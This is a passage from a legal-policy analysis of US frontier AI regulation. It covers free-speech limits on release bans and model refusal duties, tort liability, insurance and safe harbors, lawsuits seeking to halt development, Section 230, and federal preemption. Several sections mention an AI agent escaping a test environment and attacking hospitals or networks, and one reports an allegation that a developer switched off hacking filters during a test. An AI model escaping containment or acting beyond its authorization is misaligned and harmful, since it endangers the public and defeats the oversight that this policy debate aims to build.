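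These cases suggest distinguishing models that act from models that inform. An agent that hacks a power grid causes damage even if nobody reads its output, so a rule against it looks like a rule about conduct. A biology answer is dangerous only if someone reads it and acts on it. A rule against such answers depends on their content, and after *Chiles* a state will struggle to call them conduct. The state would have to show that the answers are closely tied to a crime, or persuade a judge that the rule passes a stricter test.

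### Prior restraint

Courts are especially hostile to rules that stop speech before anyone has heard it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration asked for orders to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused 6–3, holding that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders. Justice Potter Stewart thought an order would be justified only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

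In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered a magazine not to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He found that the article might help a medium-sized country build such a bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would harm the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

This is the best precedent for stopping the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but it is weak because no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information. An order against one publisher achieves little once somebody else has the material, which is a serious problem for a country trying to restrict weights that a foreign laboratory may publish.

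Licensing is another form of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner showed a film without first sending it to the state's board of censors. The Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for this kind of licensing system. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any delay before a judge rules must be short and of fixed length, and the final court decision must come promptly. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed partly because they lacked safeguards like these.

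A licensing rule that ignores content needs fewer procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people and held that *Freedman*'s conditions did not apply. The city still needed clear standards to keep officials from rejecting applicants for their views, and applicants had to be able to challenge a denial in court. An AI agency would therefore try to show that it reviews models for dangerous abilities and not for the opinions in their output.

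### Four rules tested

The table applies these tests to four invented rules, ordered from most to least likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Any of them would need only a rational basis if a court held that it affected no speech.

| Rule | Likely test if the First Amendment applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must protect unreleased weights from theft | *O'Brien* | Upheld |
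| Nobody may release the weights of certain models | *O'Brien*, or stricter if the trigger is the model's knowledge | Probably upheld if tests show a serious danger |
| Models must refuse to give weapons instructions | Strict scrutiny, or the demanding test in *Humanitarian Law Project* | Uncertain, and better if narrow |
| No model may be released without federal approval | *Freedman* or *Thomas*, depending on the criteria | Doubtful unless the criteria and deadlines are strict |

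**The security standard** is the safest under the First Amendment because it doesn't restrict what the developer communicates. Suppose it requires developers to encrypt model weights and have two employees approve any copying. A thief has no First Amendment right to steal the weights, and the developer can still publish whatever it likes. The drafter should state in the text that developers remain free to publish, because a standard that required them to keep weights secret permanently would be a ban on release.

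**A ban on releasing weights** can be too broad or too dependent on content, and fixing one fault may worsen the other. A ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10^25 operations doesn't depend on content, but it would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which people have been downloading since 2024, and a judge might well find that it restricts far more than necessary. A ban limited to models that can explain how to make a pathogen would cover fewer models, but it depends on what they can tell people.

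The best compromise may be to base the ban on tests of what people or agents can do with the model. For example, the ban could apply if beginners with the model complete a laboratory task much more often than beginners with only a search engine, or if agents built on it can break into well-defended networks without help. The state could then cite *Corley* to argue that it is restricting a capability. Legislators should also let developers publish research papers and source code, and let scientists work with the weights in secure facilities. They should lift the ban on a model once equally dangerous weights are publicly available elsewhere.

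The state has a fairly good answer to the objection that it could punish misuse instead, because a developer can't recall weights that people have copied. The same ban would be harder to justify for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

**The duty to refuse** is the only one of the four rules that directly concerns a model's outputs. If users have a full right to receive those outputs, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to prove that refusals reduce the danger and that no milder rule would be enough. A federal law would have an advantage because the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign threats in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and it might not defer to Illinois in the same way.

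Overblocking is the main practical problem. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day and 100 of them seek help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous answers and about 20,000 lawful ones. A filter that catches as many dangerous questions but wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest would stop about 1,000 lawful answers. A judge would want to know which of these filters the law requires.

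A law's liability standard also affects how much speech it restricts. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because sellers would then stock only the books they had inspected. Lawfare noted in 2024 that no reliable method existed to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards. If a law penalized developers every time a user succeeded, they would have a reason to block anything close to the prohibited subject. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

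Legislators could also copy the limits in an existing federal crime, which punishes people who teach others how to make weapons of mass destruction if they intend or know that a violent crime will follow. A model can't easily judge what a user intends, but a rule could cover only detailed, non-public instructions for listed weapons and let verified researchers request those instructions. It should not cover history, news or policy arguments. Courts would probably strike down a clause against "harmful information about biology", or a rule that let a model explain why a weapon should be banned but not why a country might want one.

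**Approval before release** is the weakest rule constitutionally, at least in the forms that sponsors have outlined. It holds back all of the model's possible output, almost all of it lawful, because a small part is dangerous. A vague public-interest standard would make the rule even weaker. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased if the government did nothing, which is the kind of delay *Freedman* was meant to prevent. Lawfare's article accepts that even a law like SB 1047 might fail intermediate scrutiny if officials rejected developers' safety certificates unread or deliberately set standards that no model could meet.

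Better drafting could change the result. Congress could list a few measurable dangers, forbid officials to consider a model's views, and give the agency 45 days to decide. To keep the model off the market longer, the agency would have to prove its case to a judge. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to this, since only a judge could halt a model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes developers wait for a final order before they can go to court.

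Under these changes, a developer could release a dangerous model only because the testers were short of staff and the agency missed its deadline. To reduce that risk, Congress could let a judge grant one short extension if the agency showed that a specific test had raised a specific concern. Congress could also keep the security standard in force throughout, so the developer would still have to protect the weights from theft while the court decided whether to allow their public release.

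## Making developers pay for harm

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer even without an AI statute, because tort law, the mostly state rules on compensation for injuries, already covers AI companies. But judges developed those rules for car crashes and faulty machines, and the rules are poorly suited to some of the worst AI disasters.

### What a victim must prove today

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused an injury that the law compensates. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) alleged in a multistate letter that, in a July test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated. If a model escaped from a test run this way and shut down a hospital's ventilators, a patient's family would have a fairly strong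 case.

The family can recover because somebody died, but businesses that only lose sales usually can't. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from shops that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not damaged the shops' property. If an AI attack stopped card payments for a week, thousands of shops might also be unable to recover their lost sales.

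Product liability lets a victim sue over a defective product without always having to prove that the company was careless. For a design defect, many states require her to show that a safer design was feasible. She must also persuade the judge that a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do its job. The judge in the *Garcia* chatbot case later allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed. Product liability also generally covers only companies that sell or distribute products, so it might not apply to an unreleased model.

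**Causation** is hard to prove when a model only helps an attacker, because the victim must show that the attack would probably not have happened without the model. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of making a pathogen on his own and a 15% chance with a model's help. If he succeeds, there is a two-in-three chance that he would have succeeded anyway, so his victims lose. A developer whose model causes a third of such attacks may therefore owe nothing. If the model instead raises the terrorist's chance to 25%, there is a 60% chance that a successful attack would have failed without it, and the victims can recover in full. In general, victims can recover only if the model more than doubles the chance of success.

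A legislature could instead make the developer pay a third of the damage. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) offers some precedent. The California Supreme Court let women injured by a drug recover from its makers according to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. But courts had sales figures for the drug, whereas experts would keep disputing the 10% and the 15%.

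**A criminal's own choice** may also relieve a company of liability. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued fertilizer manufacturers for failing to make their products less explosive. The Third Circuit dismissed the case in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), partly because the terrorists had turned a useful product into a bomb. But in 2003, a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing (*In re September 11 Litigation*), because hijacking was a danger the companies were supposed to guard against.

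AI developers would prefer to be treated like makers of general-purpose products such as fertilizer. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", referring to the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool. But a frontier developer that tests its model for help with biological weapons, and publishes the results, can hardly claim that it did not foresee a biological attack. The safety frameworks that states now require should therefore make it easier for victims to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

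**Open-weight release** adds another step, because someone may remove the model's safeguards before the attack. Two New York cases show how the argument would likely go. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a factory machine's safety gate, and the court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that the manufacturer might still have had to warn users about the danger. A warning won't deter a terrorist who wants the safeguards gone, so the victims' better argument is that the developer was careless to publish weights whose safeguards it knew people could easily remove.

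### What a statute could change

A legislature can remove some of these obstacles, but each option leaves others in place.

| Option | What it changes for a victim | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty of care | She need not argue that the developer owed care to strangers | Proving carelessness and causation |
| Strict liability | She need not prove carelessness | Proving causation, and collecting from an insolvent company |
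| Compulsory insurance | More money is available to pay her | Proving the claim itself, unless the law changes that too |
| Safe harbor | She may lose her claim if the developer met the conditions | Showing that the developer did not meet them |

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems by declaring them products, which would settle the argument about whether software is a product. Victims could sue in federal court over unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would help the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot much more than the victims of a biological attack, who would still have to prove what the attacker could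 have done without the model.

The SAFE AI Act draft contains a rule on actions that a model takes without its developer intending them. Such a rule matters because an AI agent cannot be sued, and its developer may argue that it never told the agent to break into anything. A law could provide only that lack of intent is no defense, but the victim would still have to prove carelessness. It could instead make the developer liable for the agent's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's. The second version is stronger, and it is easier to apply because courts have long experience with employer liability. It needs a limit for cases where a customer deliberately directs the agent to commit a crime.

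**Strict liability** already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Gabriel Weil wants courts to extend it to the training and use of the most capable models. A court could do this without a statute, but the usual test is whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and judges may not agree that frontier AI does. Even under strict liability, a developer might escape responsibility because a criminal misused its model. A statute should therefore state that foreseeable misuse by a third party does not end the developer's responsibility, and let the developer recover what it can from the criminal.

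**Compulsory insurance** has a well-known model in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because private companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. For a serious accident, operators must waive most of their defenses, so victims need not prove negligence. In return, the act caps the industry's liability at the roughly $16 billion total. Congress promises to consider further compensation but does not guarantee it. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

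A similar AI fund would have far fewer contributors. If ten developers each promised up to $20 billion, the fund could pay up to $200 billion, a fifth of the damage from a $1 trillion accident. The other nine companies' money would compensate victims without giving the responsible developer any reason to be more careful, but the risk of having to contribute would give developers a strong reason to monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a joint institute that inspects their plants, and their shared fund gives them a financial interest in its work. AI developers might need antitrust protection to set up a similar institute.

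Legislators should be more cautious about copying Price-Anderson's liability cap than the rest of the law. Congress wanted more reactors, and a cap encourages companies to build them. A legislature worried about catastrophic AI risk has less reason to subsidize the riskiest projects, although it might accept a cap well above what any developer could pay without the fund. Nuclear plants also need a federal license, so liability is not the only check on their safety.

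### Whether compliance should protect a developer

Two bills would shield developers that publish specified documents. One, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors in that work if it published a model card, design specifications and a list of known limitations, and kept them up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct. This arrangement makes sense for a radiologist, who can check a scan herself and carries malpractice insurance. It has little to do with catastrophes such as an escaped AI agent attacking a network, because no professional would be checking the agent's actions.

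Illinois's SB 3444 would go much further by protecting frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would be protected if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

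The shield in SB 3444 would protect developers only when the harm is catastrophic. A developer that carelessly caused $1 billion in damage could owe nothing, even though one that carelessly caused $900 million in damage could owe all of it.

Supporters of the shield have some reasonable arguments. A judgment larger than a company's value deters it no more than one equal to that value, and even a weak lawsuit can take years and frighten investors. After a disaster, a jury may decide that any precaution the company skipped was obviously necessary. A shield also rewards companies for publishing protocols and gives them a single set of rules instead of a different set in each courtroom.

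Opponents reply that the largest developers have more than enough money to pay for most accidents in the statutory range. A $5 billion judgment would hurt but not destroy a company worth hundreds of billions, so removing that liability would weaken a real incentive to prevent accidents. Victims would have to bear the loss themselves or ask taxpayers for help. And since developers write their own protocols, a company could qualify for protection by publishing one that commits it to very little.

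Medical device law suggests a way to decide how much protection from lawsuits an AI developer should get. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many injury suits over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved after a detailed safety review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed suits over a device that the agency had cleared mainly because it resembled an older one. By this reasoning, a developer should not get immunity just for publishing its safeguards, because no official has judged whether they are good enough.

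A milder safe harbor would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it met a demanding standard that an independent body had checked. The victim could rebut that presumption. Texas has a similar rule for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. The presumption should end if the developer withheld a test result or knew of a danger that the standard did not cover. This approach would give careful companies some certainty without making the standard the most they have to do.

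### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay in advance for disasters that would be too large for them to pay for afterward. A developer would owe these damages whenever a smaller accident showed that it had been risking such a disaster.

For the developer in the earlier $1 trillion example, expected harm exceeds expected liability by $900 million a year because the developer couldn't pay for all the harm. If it also has a 10% yearly chance of a warning incident, such as an escaped agent that does $10 million of damage, courts could collect the missing $900 million a year on average by charging for those incidents. They would have to charge $900 million / 0.1, or $9 billion, per incident, which is 900 times the damage.

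The point of charging early is that the developer can afford the $9 billion. Spending $300 million a year on containment would halve both risks, cutting the developer's expected punitive damages by $450 million and its ordinary liability by $50 million, so the precaution would now pay for itself. But this result depends on how courts set the charge.

| What the developer does | Yearly chance of a warning incident | Harm it could not pay, per year | Charge per incident | Expected charge per year |
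|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $900 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| Halves both risks | 5% | $450 million | $9 billion | $450 million |
| Halves only the disaster risk, and the court adjusts the charge | 10% | $450 million | $4.5 billion | $450 million |
| Halves only the disaster risk, and the court does not adjust | 10% | $450 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| Halves only the small incidents, and the court does not adjust | 5% | $900 million | $9 billion | $450 million |

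The last row is the most troubling because, if courts used a fixed charge, a developer could save $450 million a year by preventing small, visible accidents while leaving the chance of a disaster unchanged. The developer might also hide small accidents. To set the right charge, a court would have to estimate both probabilities for each developer, and nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 0.01%. That difference would change the charge about tenfold.

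The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver, exposing him to a judgment much larger than his coverage. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be acceptable. At nine to one, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages for the $10 million incident, or 1% of the charge that Weil's approach requires.

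Weil could rely on *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm weighed against punitive damages is harm to the plaintiff, and most of the $900 million is harm to other people. The Court also looks closely at how blameworthy the defendant was, and Weil would impose the charge on developers that had not been malicious or reckless. State law is a further barrier. Florida, for example, usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater.

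A statute could remove the state caps and the requirement of malice. It could also give developers fair warning of the charge, which answers one of the Court's concerns. It could not simply declare a ratio of 900 to one constitutional. A legislature has more room if it avoids punitive damages altogether:

- **Statutory damages** face a looser test. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Court upheld a $75 award to a passenger whom a railroad had overcharged by 66 cents, more than 100 times her loss. A charge of $9 billion would still test how far that case goes.
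- **A civil penalty** paid to the government must satisfy the Excessive Fines Clause, which forbids penalties grossly out of proportion to the offense. A court could consider the danger that the developer created for the public as a whole, so the state would have a better argument here than under *State Farm*.
- **A yearly risk fee** of $900 million punishes nobody and needs no incident, which makes it the safest choice constitutionally. But the government would have to estimate the risk before seeing any accident, and it would need to lower the fee when a developer improved its safety.

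The fee keeps Weil's economic logic but not the tort system, which he hoped would reduce how much regulators need to know.

### Suits to stop development

Some plaintiffs now want courts to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as an attempt to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups seek an order under California's unfair competition law and also allege a public nuisance. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words, and alleges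 that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

Florida sued earlier. Its Attorney General's complaint of 1 June asks a court to enforce the state's consumer protection law against OpenAI, end a "dangerous public nuisance" and hold Sam Altman personally liable. It also includes claims for negligence and defective design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

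On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and Altman's calls for government action. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry. Hindustan Times reported in November that the motion was still pending.

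Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but with the same counsel and much of the same text (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of their allegations concern self-harm, violence and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. The states also want to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it ensures those models are aligned with human values, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026). Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach called it "foolish" to wait for Congress (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026).

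Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general followed in November with a suit against OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. Texas also sued in October, but its attorney general's announcement concerns deception and harm to users and does not mention halting development (reprinted in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

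Private plaintiffs have asked courts to halt AI products before. A 2023 class action sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products until the company added safeguards and an independent council (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state. According to his article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

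### Who can sue, and what a court could order

A plaintiff must show that they are entitled to sue before a judge considers the danger. Under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), someone who sues in federal court over a feared future injury usually has to show that the injury is "certainly impending". Everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, and few people can show that it is about to harm them in particular. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical of such suits.

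The nonprofits improved their chances by choosing a state court, where the federal rule does not apply. California's unfair competition law still requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. Groups that work on child safety or AI risk may be able to show that they did so. The nonprofits' nuisance claim is weaker, because a private plaintiff must have suffered a special injury that differs from the public's.

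Attorneys general do not face these problems because their statutes let them sue on behalf of the public. Florida also argues that to get an injunction it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health. The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Courts disagree about whether making a product can qualify. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead from homes, because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance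 law to the sale of lawful products. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico has since won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta. Nuisance law is therefore more promising for plaintiffs in California than in some other states.

But those cases concerned harm that had already happened. For a future disaster, the best precedent may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). The Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and dig up the waste before anyone had been poisoned, because experts had shown that serious harm was highly probable. One justice added that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe, a principle the AI plaintiffs need. Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, which CBS News cites, shows that he foresaw the danger, but not that a particular model will cause harm or that stopping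 five companies would prevent it.

The developers may also argue that legislatures have already chosen a policy. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a plaintiff cannot use California's unfair competition law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. SB 53 regulates frontier models without banning them, but that probably falls short of clear permission, because requiring a company to publish its safety tests does not make everything it does afterwards fair. A drafter should state in the statute whether other claims survive.

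Any order would also have to be specific enough for the company to obey. A ban on training any model above a stated size until two named laboratories have tested it would qualify, but a ban on self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values probably would not, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. Florida's motion also faces a geographic problem. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the consumer law behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI develops its models elsewhere.

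Plaintiffs are therefore more likely to win orders against false safety claims, or penalties for past conduct, than a general halt. Even if a judge refuses to order a halt, the judge could let the rest of the case proceed, and the plaintiffs could then demand internal safety records.

### Free speech and Section 230 as defenses

A developer that loses on the facts may still have a First Amendment defense, because a damages award can suppress speech as a fine can. The Supreme Court established this for libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

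The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man hired a contract killer to murder his former wife, their disabled son and the boy's nurse. The killer followed a book called *Hit Man*, which gave detailed instructions for murder. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' relatives sue the publisher for aiding the crime. The court relied on the publisher's concession, made for purposes of the motion, that it intended to assist criminals and knew they would use the book. The case later settled.

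An AI developer would not concede that. It would point out that it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the court in *Rice* suggested that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough for liability. Victims could reply that a chatbot, unlike a book, answers a particular person, who may have just described his plan. If the company's monitoring had flagged that conversation and staff had done nothing, the case would look more like *Rice*. *Winter* favors the developer on claims of ordinary carelessness, because the court there also refused to make the publisher check the mushroom book's accuracy.

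Strict liability for the content of a model's answers would be even harder to defend. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from holding publishers liable for libel without fault, because it feared they would also stop printing true statements. By analogy, a statute should require at least recklessness before holding a developer liable for dangerous information in a model's answer. It can safely impose strict liability for an agent's break-ins, because those are conduct rather than speech.

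Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is a separate defense. It protects online services from suits that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. A social network can use it when a user posts a bomb recipe. A chatbot composes its own answer, so the developer would have to argue that the information came from the user's prompt or the people who wrote the training data. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Assembling a working recipe from scattered sources seems to do that. The defense is stronger when a model quotes a web page word for word.

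Section 230 should not protect a developer whose AI agent steals files or shuts down a power plant, because the victim's claim has nothing to do with publishing. States can't narrow Section 230, so only Congress can remove the remaining doubt about whether it covers chatbots. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to remove the immunity for claims involving generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

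## Whether states or Congress should decide

Section 230 already limits what states can do about harmful content online. Congress could go much further and displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. President Trump has tried to discourage such laws without waiting for Congress. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's November 2025 demand for "one Federal Standard" and argues that preempting state laws will require a bipartisan compromise.

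### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state, so it has to deal with each difference between state laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may cause some services to leave strict states. This is a weak argument against frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Schruers's example was online safety law, where some rules require websites to verify users' ages and others restrict the personal information they need to do it. The three frontier laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the deadlines in New York and Illinois, as well as the longer one in California.

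A stronger argument concerns expertise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that serious regulation of advanced AI will almost certainly fall to the federal government, which has far more technical staff and experience than any state and needs years to prepare. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules, so nobody can fill in its vague requirements for auditors. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Federal officials can also use classified information about weapons, which state officials rarely see.

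The effects of an AI disaster would cross state lines. A state that hosts a developer gets jobs and tax revenue, while most of the possible victims live elsewhere, so it may regulate too little. A large state like California can also set rules for people who had no vote on them, because developers rarely build a separate model for it. A March 2026 White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

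### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output.

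Those assumptions imply a large effect on output. Federal revenue is about 17% of the country's output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output, nearly 1% of what the economy is likely to produce over the decade. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the saving would fall to about $320 billion. If they didn't slow it at all, the saving would be about $40 billion.

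The estimate is also of little use for judging frontier laws, because it covers state AI laws in general. California's SB 53 puts no duties on businesses that only use AI, so repealing it would do little to speed adoption. A federal replacement would also have costs.

Suppose ten states each pass a different frontier AI law, and ten developers must each spend $5 million a year to comply with each one. Compliance would cost $500 million a year in total, compared with $50 million for a single federal law. If each developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, as in the earlier example, the expected harm from all ten is $10 billion a year. The extra $450 million is then worth paying if the state laws prevent at least 4.5% more of that harm than the federal law would. Ten nearly identical state laws probably wouldn't prevent that much more, though one much stricter law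 might.

### The case for state laws

The simplest argument for state laws is that three states enacted frontier laws in under ten months, while Congress has passed none. None of the three December panelists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), did not expect one, and Fiefia was not confident there would be one.

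States can also revise their laws quickly. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after Governor Hochul signed it. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and Congress could learn from the differences between their laws. After a few years, officials could check whether New York's incident reports, due within 72 hours, are less accurate than California's, due within 15 days. But the three state laws are mostly copies of one another, and serious incidents may be too rare for a reliable comparison.

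Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Great American AI Act draft would turn today's floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock agrees that this is a serious danger. He likes the draft's federal rules but thinks its preemption clause would make the bill as a whole harmful, because Congress might leave a 2026 framework in place while models became more dangerous.

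The two main arguments for a national rule are the need for federal expertise and the cost of complying with state laws. The need for expertise is a good reason to pass a federal law but not to displace state laws, because CAISI could hire experts and write rules while those laws stayed in force. Compliance costs are a reason to displace state laws, but for frontier developers they are probably small compared with the harm at issue. Displacing a stricter state law therefore makes sense mainly when the federal law reduces catastrophic risk at least as well.

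### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces, and courts decide what that wording covers.

Conflict preemption applies even if the federal statute has no preemption clause. It displaces a state law if nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A stricter state rule usually passes the first test. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court let California demand oilier avocados than federal standards required, because growers could satisfy both rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. Results under the second test are harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court barred a suit that blamed Honda for not choosing airbags, because federal regulators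 had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Court held that the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety. But it upheld California's freeze on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. No current federal statute covers frontier AI thoroughly enough to preempt state law this way. A federal licensing system might, so its sponsors should specify in the bill whether states may add their own requirements.

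### One state rule under each clause

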